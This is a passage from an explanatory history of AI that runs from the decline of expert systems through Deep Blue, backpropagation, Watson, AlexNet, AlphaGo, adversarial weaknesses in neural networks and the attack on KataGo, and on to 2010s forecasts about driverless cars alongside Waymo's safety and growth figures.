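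Haigh attributes the difference mainly to skills, since most companies struggled to develop the expertise that expert systems needed. The availability of content may have mattered more. Databases and expert-system shells both started empty, but companies already had orders, wages and stock records to put in a database, and clerks could enter more. An expert system needed knowledge that was in specialists' heads, and each rule took an interview to extract and often another to correct. An investor who looked only at the prototypes would have had trouble telling which technology would last.

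Rules survived inside other products. Oracle and other database vendors added rule processing to their systems, and during the 1990s companies sold much the same idea under the name "business logic".

### How the government programmes ended

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the autonomous land vehicle, the test case of its Strategic Computing Initiative. Budget cuts contributed, but most of the programme's work, except for speech recognition, had also disappointed. DARPA's leaders quietly redirected their computing research towards high-performance numerical calculation. Some of the vehicle money had a lasting effect because it had supported the Navlab group at Carnegie Mellon. In 1995 a Navlab minivan steered itself for about 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brake.

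Japan's Fifth Generation project ran until 1992 and cost about $400 million. Its engineers built computers with hundreds of processors that carried out logical inferences in parallel, but they did not produce the planned machines that could converse in ordinary language. The project attracted little commercial interest, and the government gave the software away. Phillips reviews books that attribute the project's shortcomings to overly high expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new type of research centre, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. The fear that Japan was about to dominate the field, which had helped to release a lot of money in the United States and Britain, was unfounded.

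Cyc, Doug Lenat's attempt to write down everyday knowledge, outlasted both. Lenat wrote in 1995 that about a hundred person-years of work had gone into Cyc since 1984. Haigh reports a cost of $500 million, which would be $5 million per person-year, so his figure almost certainly covers the whole MCC consortium. Lenat had estimated that the job would take twenty times as much work, so Cyc's condition when it left MCC in 1994 was not a full test of his plan.

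Cyc's knowledge base has grown to 30 million rules, but the system never reached the stage at which it could learn everything else by reading, as planned. One reason, according to Haigh, is that a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and everyday knowledge is full of apparent contradictions, such as "there are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire."

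The disaster Drew McDermott sketched in 1984 had only partly happened by the end of the decade, so Haigh's claim that it was taking place "just as described" goes too far. The vehicle failed and some groups renamed their work, but Japan did not pull out immediately, and several of the start-ups lasted for years. Carnegie Group survived until a British firm bought it in 1998. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

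The American winter was still real. Grants became harder to get, sales slumped and investors stopped funding new firms. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. It is much less clear that funding and interest both fell in the 1970s.

### How Deep Blue searched

Computer chess kept improving throughout the AI winter. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon began building chess machines in the mid-1980s, and some of them continued the work at IBM. Their machine Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

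Deep Blue chose a move by looking ahead through possible moves and replies. It scored the position at the end of each sequence using about 8,000 features, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming each side would choose its best move.

Alpha-beta pruning let a game-playing program skip most of the possibilities without changing the result. Suppose the program has already found that move A leads to a score of at least +1. It then finds a reply to move B that brings the score down to −3. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −3. That is worse than A, so the program can skip the other replies to B.

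A chess position offers about 35 legal moves. To look twelve turns ahead, six for each side, a program would have to consider:

without pruning: 35¹² ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸ positions

with pruning, at best: 2 × 35⁶ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁹ positions

Deep Blue had 480 special chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the first search, without pruning, would take over 500 years, and the second, with pruning, about 18 seconds. Pruning works this well only if the program examines the best moves first. Even so, Deep Blue searched about twelve turns ahead in a typical position and much further along forcing lines. The combinatorial explosion remained, but in chess, searching twelve turns ahead with a good scoring rule was enough to beat the best human player.

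Very little of this was useful elsewhere. The chips generated chess moves, and grandmasters had helped to tune the scores. Go has roughly 250 legal moves in a position, so the same calculation at the same speed would take about four weeks for one move, and nobody knew how to write a good scoring rule for it. Most work outside games suits this method even less. A manager deciding whom to hire has no complete list of options, no exact rules for what happens next and no agreed way to score the result.

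### Easy for people, hard for machines

Deep Blue could not move its own pieces. One of its builders sat opposite Kasparov, read his moves off the board, typed them in and made the computer's replies by hand. A child could have done this, but in 1997 building a machine to do it reliably with any ordinary chess set and table would have been a difficult robotics project.

Hans Moravec had described the pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it seems hard to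 people because they are not very good at it.

I. J. Good had made a similar point in 1962 when he guessed that matching a small lizard would be the hard part. The observation helps counter the assumption that a machine that can do tasks people find hard can also do tasks they find easy. It is weaker as a general law, because some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, and others are hard for both, such as forecasting next month's weather. People don't collect these cases because they aren't striking. The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but it gives no estimate of how long a particular skill will take to automate.

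Expert systems did not extend to vision and speech partly because people cannot state the rules they use for these tasks. A knowledge engineer can interview a doctor about antibiotics, but nobody can say how they recognise a face or tell one spoken word from another, so a program has to find the rules some other way.

### Learning from data under other names

IBM had been working on such a way since the 1970s. Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group did not try to give a computer knowledge of grammar or of the world. It looked for the words that were most probable given the sound:

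P(words | sound) is proportional to P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the recording, and the second how likely people are to use those words in that order. Suppose a recording fits "a bag of flour" and "a bag of flower" equally well. If "flour" follows "bag of" thirty times as often as "flower" in a large collection of text, the program rates "flour" as 30 times more likely, without using any facts about baking. IBM estimated such probabilities from whatever text it could find, including 100 million words of legal documents it had digitized for its defense in an antitrust case.

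By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but it was hard to demonstrate because a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. IBM did not call the system AI, yet it proved more important for later language technology than Deep Blue's televised victory. IBM extended the statistical approach to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical parsing had displaced systems with hand-written rules in mainstream language research. By the end of the 1990s people could buy a program for a home computer that transcribed continuous speech well enough to be useful.

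Reasoning under uncertainty improved too. MYCIN's method of combining certainties could count the same laboratory result twice if two rules relied on it. In a 1988 book, Judea Pearl set out Bayesian networks, which represent facts as points and draw links between those that directly affect each other. Two conclusions that depend on one laboratory result both link to the same point, so the calculation accounts for the shared evidence. Leading researchers adopted probabilistic methods within a few years. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which gave these methods special attention, became the standard one after 1995.

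Neural networks had a slower revival. Adding a middle layer of units removes the limits that Minsky and Papert had proved for single-layer machines. For instance, a network can detect when exactly one of two sensors is on if one middle unit responds when at least one is on and another responds when both are. The output then subtracts the second from the first. But it was hard to work out how to adjust the weights leading into the middle layer, because the training examples give correct answers only for the output.

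In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how a method called backpropagation could do this. They replaced the perceptron's sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve s, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. In the simplest case an input x goes through a weight u to one middle unit h, and then through a weight v to the output y:

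h = s(ux) and y = s(vh)

error = ½(y − t)², where t is the correct answer

effect of v on the error: (y − t) × s′(vh) × h

effect of u on the error: (y − t) × s′(vh) × v × s′(ux) × x

Here s′ is the slope of the curve. The first two factors are the same in both lines, so the program calculates them once at the output and passes them back to the earlier layer. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The same calculation works for any number of layers, though training large networks took far more data and computing power than most researchers had.

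Reading handwritten digits was a small enough problem for the computers of the time. Bell Labs trained neural networks on examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial machines for reading cheques. These machines regularly read handwriting that their builders had not chosen, although they only had to distinguish ten digits.

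Most of the researchers who developed these networks worked outside the leading American AI laboratories. They called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, partly to avoid AI's bad reputation and partly because the field's main societies still favoured programs that manipulated symbols. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students applied neural networks to speech in a summer project at Microsoft, and within months they matched a system that a large company had been developing for more than a decade. Two years later Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

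## The deep learning demonstrations of the 2010s

Most AI researchers still ignored neural networks in 2011, and the decade's first famous demonstration, an IBM computer built to compete in a television quiz, made little use of them. Over the next five years, deep learning produced results in image recognition, video games and Go that many specialists had expected much later or not at all.

### Watson on *Jeopardy!*

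In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two former champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. A right answer on the show wins the value of the clue, and a wrong one loses it. If a contestant has probability p of being right about a clue worth v dollars, the average gain from answering is:

p × v − (1 − p) × v = (2p − 1) × v

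This is positive only when p is above one half, so Watson needed a good estimate of its chances as well as good answers. It worked roughly as follows:

1. It analysed the clue to find out what kind of thing the answer should be, such as a city or a novelist.
2. It searched millions of stored documents for passages that resembled the clue, and drew up a list of candidate answers.
3. Many small programs scored each candidate, for example on whether the dates fitted.
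4. A formula that IBM had fitted to old clues turned the scores into a probability. Watson pressed the buzzer if the best candidate's probability was high enough.

Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, describes Watson's method as finding phrases statistically similar to the clue. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), emphasized the variety of its techniques, which ranged from Bayesian inference to deductive reasoning. In both descriptions, engineers had built Watson to answer one kind of question.

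Jeopardy!'s writers supplied the clues, which made the match a better test than SHRDLU's dialogue. But the organisers left out clues with pictures or sound, Watson received the clues as electronic text, and nearly every answer on the show is also the title of a Wikipedia article. Watson answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities", though it had bet only $947.

Jennings wrote beneath his last answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords". In an article that week, he described himself and Rutter as the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to thinking machines. IBM later pitched Watson as a revolution in medicine, then sold it "for parts", in the words of Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

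### AlexNet and a million photographs

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which people recruited online labelled by hand. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest on part of it, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Contestants did not have the correct labels for the test photographs.

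The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. The table combines results from the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and from *Deep Image* (2015).

| Entry in 2012 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, with extra training photographs | 15.3% |
| AlexNet, with the contest's photographs only | 16.4% |
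| Second place (a team called ISI) | 26.2% |
| Third place (a team called VGG) | 27.0% |

Less than one percentage point separated second place from third, while AlexNet was almost ten points ahead of both even without the extra photographs.

The network had eight layers of adjustable weights, and the first five used convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights across the whole picture, so a pattern that it learns to detect in one corner also registers in the others. The saving is enormous. AlexNet's input was 150,528 numbers and its first layer had 290,400 units:

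every unit connected to every input: 150,528 × 290,400 ≈ 44 billion weights

96 sliding detectors, each 11 × 11 pixels in 3 colours: 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights

The detectors in the first layer came to respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later layers combined their outputs. The last layer gave a probability for each category.

AlexNet learned its weights by backpropagation, as networks of the 1980s had, but its units computed their outputs differently. The earlier networks passed each unit's total through an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Because backpropagation multiplies by the slope of the curve, a unit whose total falls on a flat part hardly learns. AlexNet's units output their total if it was positive and 0 otherwise. In a smaller network, this change cut the training needed to reach a given error rate by a factor of six.

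With 60 million weights, the network could easily have memorised its training photographs instead of learning what they had in common. To prevent this, the team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, and switched off a random half of the units in two layers each time it processed a picture. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors sold for video games.

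According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, most computer vision researchers had assumed that nobody would ever solve the task just by showing a neural network labelled examples. One former sceptic recalls in Communications of the ACM that he had told Hinton the field would need to see results on the real-world photographs it used itself. When Hinton's group produced them, everyone at the contest workshop was impressed, but people asked whether the method would work on other tasks and whether other laboratories could reproduce it. Within a year or two, researchers had adapted AlexNet to find and label several objects in one picture, and set new records. This is stronger evidence than the contest result, because other people chose the new task after AlexNet existed.

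*Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), a front-page article in the New York Times, described machines that might converse, drive cars and work in factories. It quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, who said that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed". Two days later Marcus called deep learning "important work, with immediate practical applications", and he repeated this assessment in Nautilus in 2018. But he considered deep learning only part of what an intelligent machine would need, because it had no obvious way to represent, for example, what objects are used for.

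The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired this part of the contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that people sometimes called the 2015 result "super-human", because a trained person makes about 5% errors. That figure comes from one of two people whom *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) tested after they had practised the categories. Their error rates were 5.1% and 12.0%. The contest also allowed five guesses per image, which lowered the error rates. AlexNet's first guess was wrong more than a third of the time.

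### One method for many games

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In 2013 it described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, and in 2015 it published results for 49 games.

The network received the last four screens as grey pixels. For each joystick action it produced a number Q, an estimate of the points the player would collect from then on. After each move, the program compared its estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

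target = points just scored + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

The constant γ, a little below 1, makes later points count for less. Suppose the network estimates 8 for a move that scores 1 point, and its highest estimate for any move on the next screen is 10. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so backpropagation adjusts the weights to raise the estimate from 8 towards 10.9. Over millions of moves, the estimates for earlier moves gradually come to include the later points they made possible.

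DeepMind compared the results with those of a professional games tester, and counted 75% of the tester's score as human level. The program reached this level in 29 of the 49 games, though it had practiced each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the tester had practiced for about two hours. The program did extremely well at Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. It scored almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long series of moves before earning any points. Random play hardly ever reached the first reward, so the program had almost nothing to learn from.

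According to a widely shared video, after 240 minutes of training on Breakout, DeepMind's system "realizes that digging a tunnel" through the bricks is the best way to win. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, was more careful in 2015, calling the program a first significant rung on the ladder to general-purpose learning machines, which he thought were still many decades away. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each one, so although the learning method was fairly general, each network could play only the game it was trained on.

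### AlphaGo and the missing decade

After Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired in May 2014 that it would take "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like making predictions. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one.

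Deep Blue's kind of search was hopeless in Go, so AlphaGo learned which moves to consider and how to score positions. One network, trained on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, estimated which moves such a player would consider. It then improved by playing against copies of itself. A second network used positions from these games to learn how likely each side was to win. In simplified form, the search repeatedly followed the move with the highest value of:

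average result so far + P ÷ (1 + N)

P is the first network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose move A has averaged 0.50 in nine tries with P = 0.4, and move B has averaged 0.45 in one try with P = 0.2. A scores 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 and B scores 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the search tries B next. The search tries moves with a high P early, but keeps trying them only if the results are good.

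Coulom's estimate was about eight years too late and Hut's about eighty, so experts can predict success at a narrow task far too late as well as too early. But the early victory was evidence about general intelligence only if Go required it, and people had already been wrong to think that chess did. AlphaGo was stronger evidence than Deep Blue because its networks resembled AlexNet's and it learned much of its skill, but Go still offered exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games.

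Researchers differed over how much this meant. LeCun wrote that month that if intelligence were a cake, reinforcement learning would be only the cherry on top. The cake itself was learning without labels or rewards, which he said nobody knew how to do. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that AlphaGo looked like a real jump, larger than one would expect if all teams progressed evenly. But he thought computing had seen similar jumps for seventy years, and that the people tempted to say "Oh my God, we're almost there" were inexperienced.

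### Changing the test slightly

If the Atari player had understood tunnels and walls, it should have coped with a slightly different wall. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious tested this with A3C, a more efficient successor to DeepMind's program. They took players trained on Breakout and moved the paddle to a different height or put a solid wall in the middle of the screen. A person would adjust almost at once, but Marcus (2018) reports in *Deep Learning* that the trained players failed. The paddle is always at the same height in ordinary Breakout, so training never rewarded a network for recognising it anywhere else.

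Vicarious was promoting a rival method, which coped with several of the variations but apparently could not play as many different games. Marcus had also founded a company that was looking for alternatives to deep learning. But his team found similar failures in a slalom game, and researchers at Berkeley and OpenAI, who were not selling a rival method, showed that small alterations could mislead several kinds of game-playing program.

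Image classifiers could go wrong even when a picture looked unchanged. A single perceptron with as many inputs as AlexNet shows why. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and someone changes every value by 0.005, which is too little to see. If each change goes in whichever direction raises the total, then:

change in the total = 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 7.5

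Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically altering the total by only about 0.02. A classifier can therefore be accurate under ordinary noise and still fail when someone calculates the worst possible change. The same method works on deep networks, although they are more complicated than a single sum.

Image-recognition networks also failed without invisible changes to the image. Marcus lists yellow and black stripes mistaken for a school bus, lightly defaced stop signs mistaken for speed limit signs, and a 3D-printed turtle mistaken for a rifle. Programs that answered questions about a paragraph had a similar weakness. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to each paragraph in 2017, the average accuracy of sixteen such programs fell from 75% to 36%.

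Critics had searched for these failures, just as builders search for successes to show, so one turtle classified as a rifle is little evidence of how often a classifier is wrong on ordinary photographs. The failures are better evidence of what the networks had learned, because no person who knew what a rifle was would make that mistake.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

This criticism also applied to Go programs, even though they had trained against a strong opponent. By 2022 the best freely available program, KataGo, was much stronger than any human. That year a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Ordinary amateurs could still beat the attacker.

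The most effective trick of the program trained to beat KataGo was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo kept rating its position as almost won until it could no longer save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. The same approach worked against other leading programs. KataGo's weights do not change between games, so it does not learn from such a loss before the next game, as a human professional probably would.

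In 2024 the researchers reported tests of three repairs. Each time, they trained a new attacker against the repaired program:

| Repair | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers trained it on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| The researchers trained it against a series of nine attackers | 81% |
| The researchers replaced the convolutional network with a different design | 78% |

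The first two repairs helped against the attacks used in training, but new attacks still succeeded, and most of them were variations on surrounding a ring. The third result suggests that convolution, which processes small patches of the board, was not the whole cause. KataGo is still strong in normal play, but these results show that a program can beat every human champion, which most people would have considered proof of mastery, and still have a weakness that an amateur can learn to exploit.

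### Hanson's pipes and Marcus's even numbers

Hanson's argument in 2016 was about money and hardly at all about whether machines understood anything. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, he compared deep learning to an improvement that works only on the largest pipes. It makes for dramatic demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes is in small ones. He had heard from people in the business that most firms that wanted advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression is a century-old method that fits a formula such as:

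sales = a + b × price

Suppose that of every $100 firms gain from prediction, $90 comes from small problems and $10 from large ones. A method that doubles the value of the large ones adds $10. If firms follow fashion and use it on small problems too, and its extra cost cancels 12% of the value there, they lose $10.80, for a net loss of $0.80. These figures are invented, but Hanson thought a net loss of this kind was possible.

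Hanson also set a standard for calling this boom different from earlier ones. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson replied that even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be within the historical range for automation. To be clearly outside that range, automation would also have to displace workers in ten more occupations of that size in the same period. Because he had heard that most attempts to use the new methods created less value than the old methods did, he concluded that the boom "must soon bust".

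His point about small problems was sensible, but his evidence was mostly what people had told him. He also assumed that deep learning would remain a tool for making predictions from a firm's own data. A system that could write or program would be useful even to a firm with no data to clean up, and language models were the reason the boom grew instead of ending soon.

Marcus's objection in 2018 was to the method itself. He illustrated it with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy a number from input to output. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, one answered 14:

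input: 1111 (15)

output: 1110 (14)

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit had never been trained to produce a 1. A person would see that the rule was to copy the input. Marcus concluded that networks could fill in gaps between their training examples but not go beyond them, and that adding units or layers did not help. He saw the same weakness in the Breakout players and the misled classifiers.

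His ten concerns included that deep learning needed too much data, could not explain its answers, made little use of existing knowledge and did not distinguish causes from correlations. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", so much of the list described deep learning as it was in 2018 and did not predict its future. He wanted to combine deep learning with other tools, not abandon it, and he warned that disappointment over chatbots or driverless cars could bring another AI winter. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) was "tempted to agree" that deep learning was no silver bullet.

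Some of his claims went further than the evidence. He asked whether you could make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that deep learning "has little to offer such problems". As far as he knew, nobody had tried applying deep learning to them. Within a few years, language models could answer questions of this kind.

### The reply from scale

Optimists could point out that the same methods kept improving with more data and computing power, without having to show that the networks of 2012 or 2018 understood the world. Hinton told the New York Times in 2012 that one only had to "keep making it bigger and faster, and it will get better". Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to improve on AlexNet "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Later ImageNet results supported them, although new designs also contributed to the improvement.

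The gains extended beyond photographs. In 2012 Hinton's students won a contest to predict which molecules might make useful drugs, with no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. Microsoft reported 30% fewer errors in speech recognition. Successes on such different tasks are stronger evidence of progress than five records on one test.

In 2016 Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, claimed that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". Marcus replied that people take less than a second to understand a sentence or tell a turtle from a rifle. Ng was generalizing from progress on problems with plenty of labelled examples to everything people do quickly, which is close to the first-step fallacy.

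More computing power had not overcome the combinatorial explosion in the search programs of the 1960s. Hinton himself worried in 2017 that convolutional networks might face a similar problem. They can recognize an object in different positions in a picture, but they may need separate examples for other kinds of change, such as a new viewing angle. The number of pictures needed to cover every combination of these changes could then grow exponentially.

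The disagreement was therefore about whether enough data would cover most of the cases that matter, even if networks never learned to go beyond their training. Marcus thought this might work for pictures but was less likely to work for language, since people can always produce sentences that nobody has said before. The Go program KataGo could generate as many practice games as its developers could pay for, yet training on them still left a weakness that an amateur could exploit. But the optimists could reply that the program was superhuman in almost every game anyone actually played.

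## What became of the 2010s promises on cars, medicine and jobs

A weakness that shows up in one Go game in a thousand does little harm, but a similar weakness in a car or a cancer program can kill somebody. Most of the cases these products must handle also come from customers rather than builders. During the 2010s executives and researchers nevertheless promised driverless cars, automated radiology, computer advice on cancer and the automation of much ordinary work, often giving dates.

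The dates help separate early forecasts, which came true later than predicted, from false ones, which had not come true by their date and show little sign of doing so in the form described. Many famous forecasts combine several claims, some of which have proved much more accurate than others.

### Ten years from a ride to a service

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone on public streets through a neighbourhood of Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. The car found its position on a detailed map, detected nearby objects with lasers, radar and cameras, predicted where they would move and planned a path between them. Google's project became the company Waymo, which began offering rides to the public in Austin in 2025.

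Companies had promised much faster progress:

| Who and when | What would exist | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Driverless cars that ordinary people could ride in | 2017 | Waymo opened a service without drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in a ride service | 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
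| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Driverless cars providing most Lyft rides | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| General Motors, 2017 | A driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM disbanded it in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and gave some 70,000 paid rides a day in 2026 |
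| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list, of twenty predictions that major executives made in about 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). Brooks is a sceptic and may have picked weak predictions, but they came from the people running the industry.

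Waymo's service has since grown quickly, from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The article said a million a week by early 2026 was more than likely if growth continued at that rate. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000. It passed 500,000 later that year, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Even though the technology already worked, assuming that growth would continue at the same rate produced a forecast more than double the actual figure.

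By November 2026 Waymo's cars were operating in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), though they still could not take passengers to Los Angeles International Airport. In February, Waymo served six metropolitan areas. It said then that new funding would help it reach more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo, but by early December it had added about nine.

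No one has shown that the robotaxi business makes money, either. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's. The original case for robotaxis was that removing the driver would make rides cheap, but Waymo still pays people to advise the cars remotely, clean them, plug them in and shut doors that passengers leave open.

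Forecasts that some large cities would have a driverless taxi service were therefore roughly three to five years too early. Forecasts that such cars would soon replace most human drivers, or most of Lyft's drivers, were false. Many people in the 2010s also imagined a family car that could drive itself anywhere, and so far that has not happened. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that no company claimed to have a car that could drive itself in all places and weather conditions.

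### A sceptic marks his own forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions with dates for self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to what he saw as hype, including fears that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a certain year.

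He expected driverless taxis with fixed pick-up points in one major American city no earlier than 2021, and in 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. The second prediction looks likely to hold. At the start of 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities by the end of the year. Waymo passed ten, but it would have to more than triple its number of cities during 2027 to prove him wrong.

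Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they want, even within a limited area, would arrive no earlier than 2032. In his 2025 comments he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. In what he calls "hemming and hawing", he does not count the prediction as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

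Brooks has a point about the staff, since a car that needs a person's help every few miles would not be the product companies promised. But the companies don't publish how often their cars need help, and Brooks says only that people believe it is "every few miles". In his 2018 prediction, he also described what passengers could do and didn't mention helpers in an office. Most readers would probably judge that prediction too pessimistic.

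A "no earlier than" prediction also remains correct if the event never happens, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by choosing distant dates. Brooks judges himself more strictly than the wording requires. He expected electric cars to reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and when their share stayed below 10% for most of 2025, he called himself far too optimistic. His record is good evidence that the executives were wrong about speed, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict when a technology will arrive.

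### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Deaths on the road are so rare that even a perfect car would need a long time to prove itself. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how long. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is:

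(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF)

Suppose the car is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, so that F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To rule this out with 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a car this dangerous would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ F ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to show that their death rate is below the human rate. Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the injury rate is below the human rate would take only about 4 million miles.

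Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show their cars were safe by test driving alone before releasing them. Waymo instead got most of its miles by carrying passengers. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure.

But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person was killed. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver did nothing wrong. If that death counts, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.74 and the requirement rises to 435 million miles. The national rate also covers country roads, freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's figures are for ordinary streets in five urban areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité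 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Over the same miles, Waymo counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death and estimates that human drivers would have had about 58. Its rate of crashes with any injury was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The human rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without the correction it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

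These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group funded by American insurers, has found something similar. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had a 68% lower rate of crashes that a person would typically report to the police. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that only 22% met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

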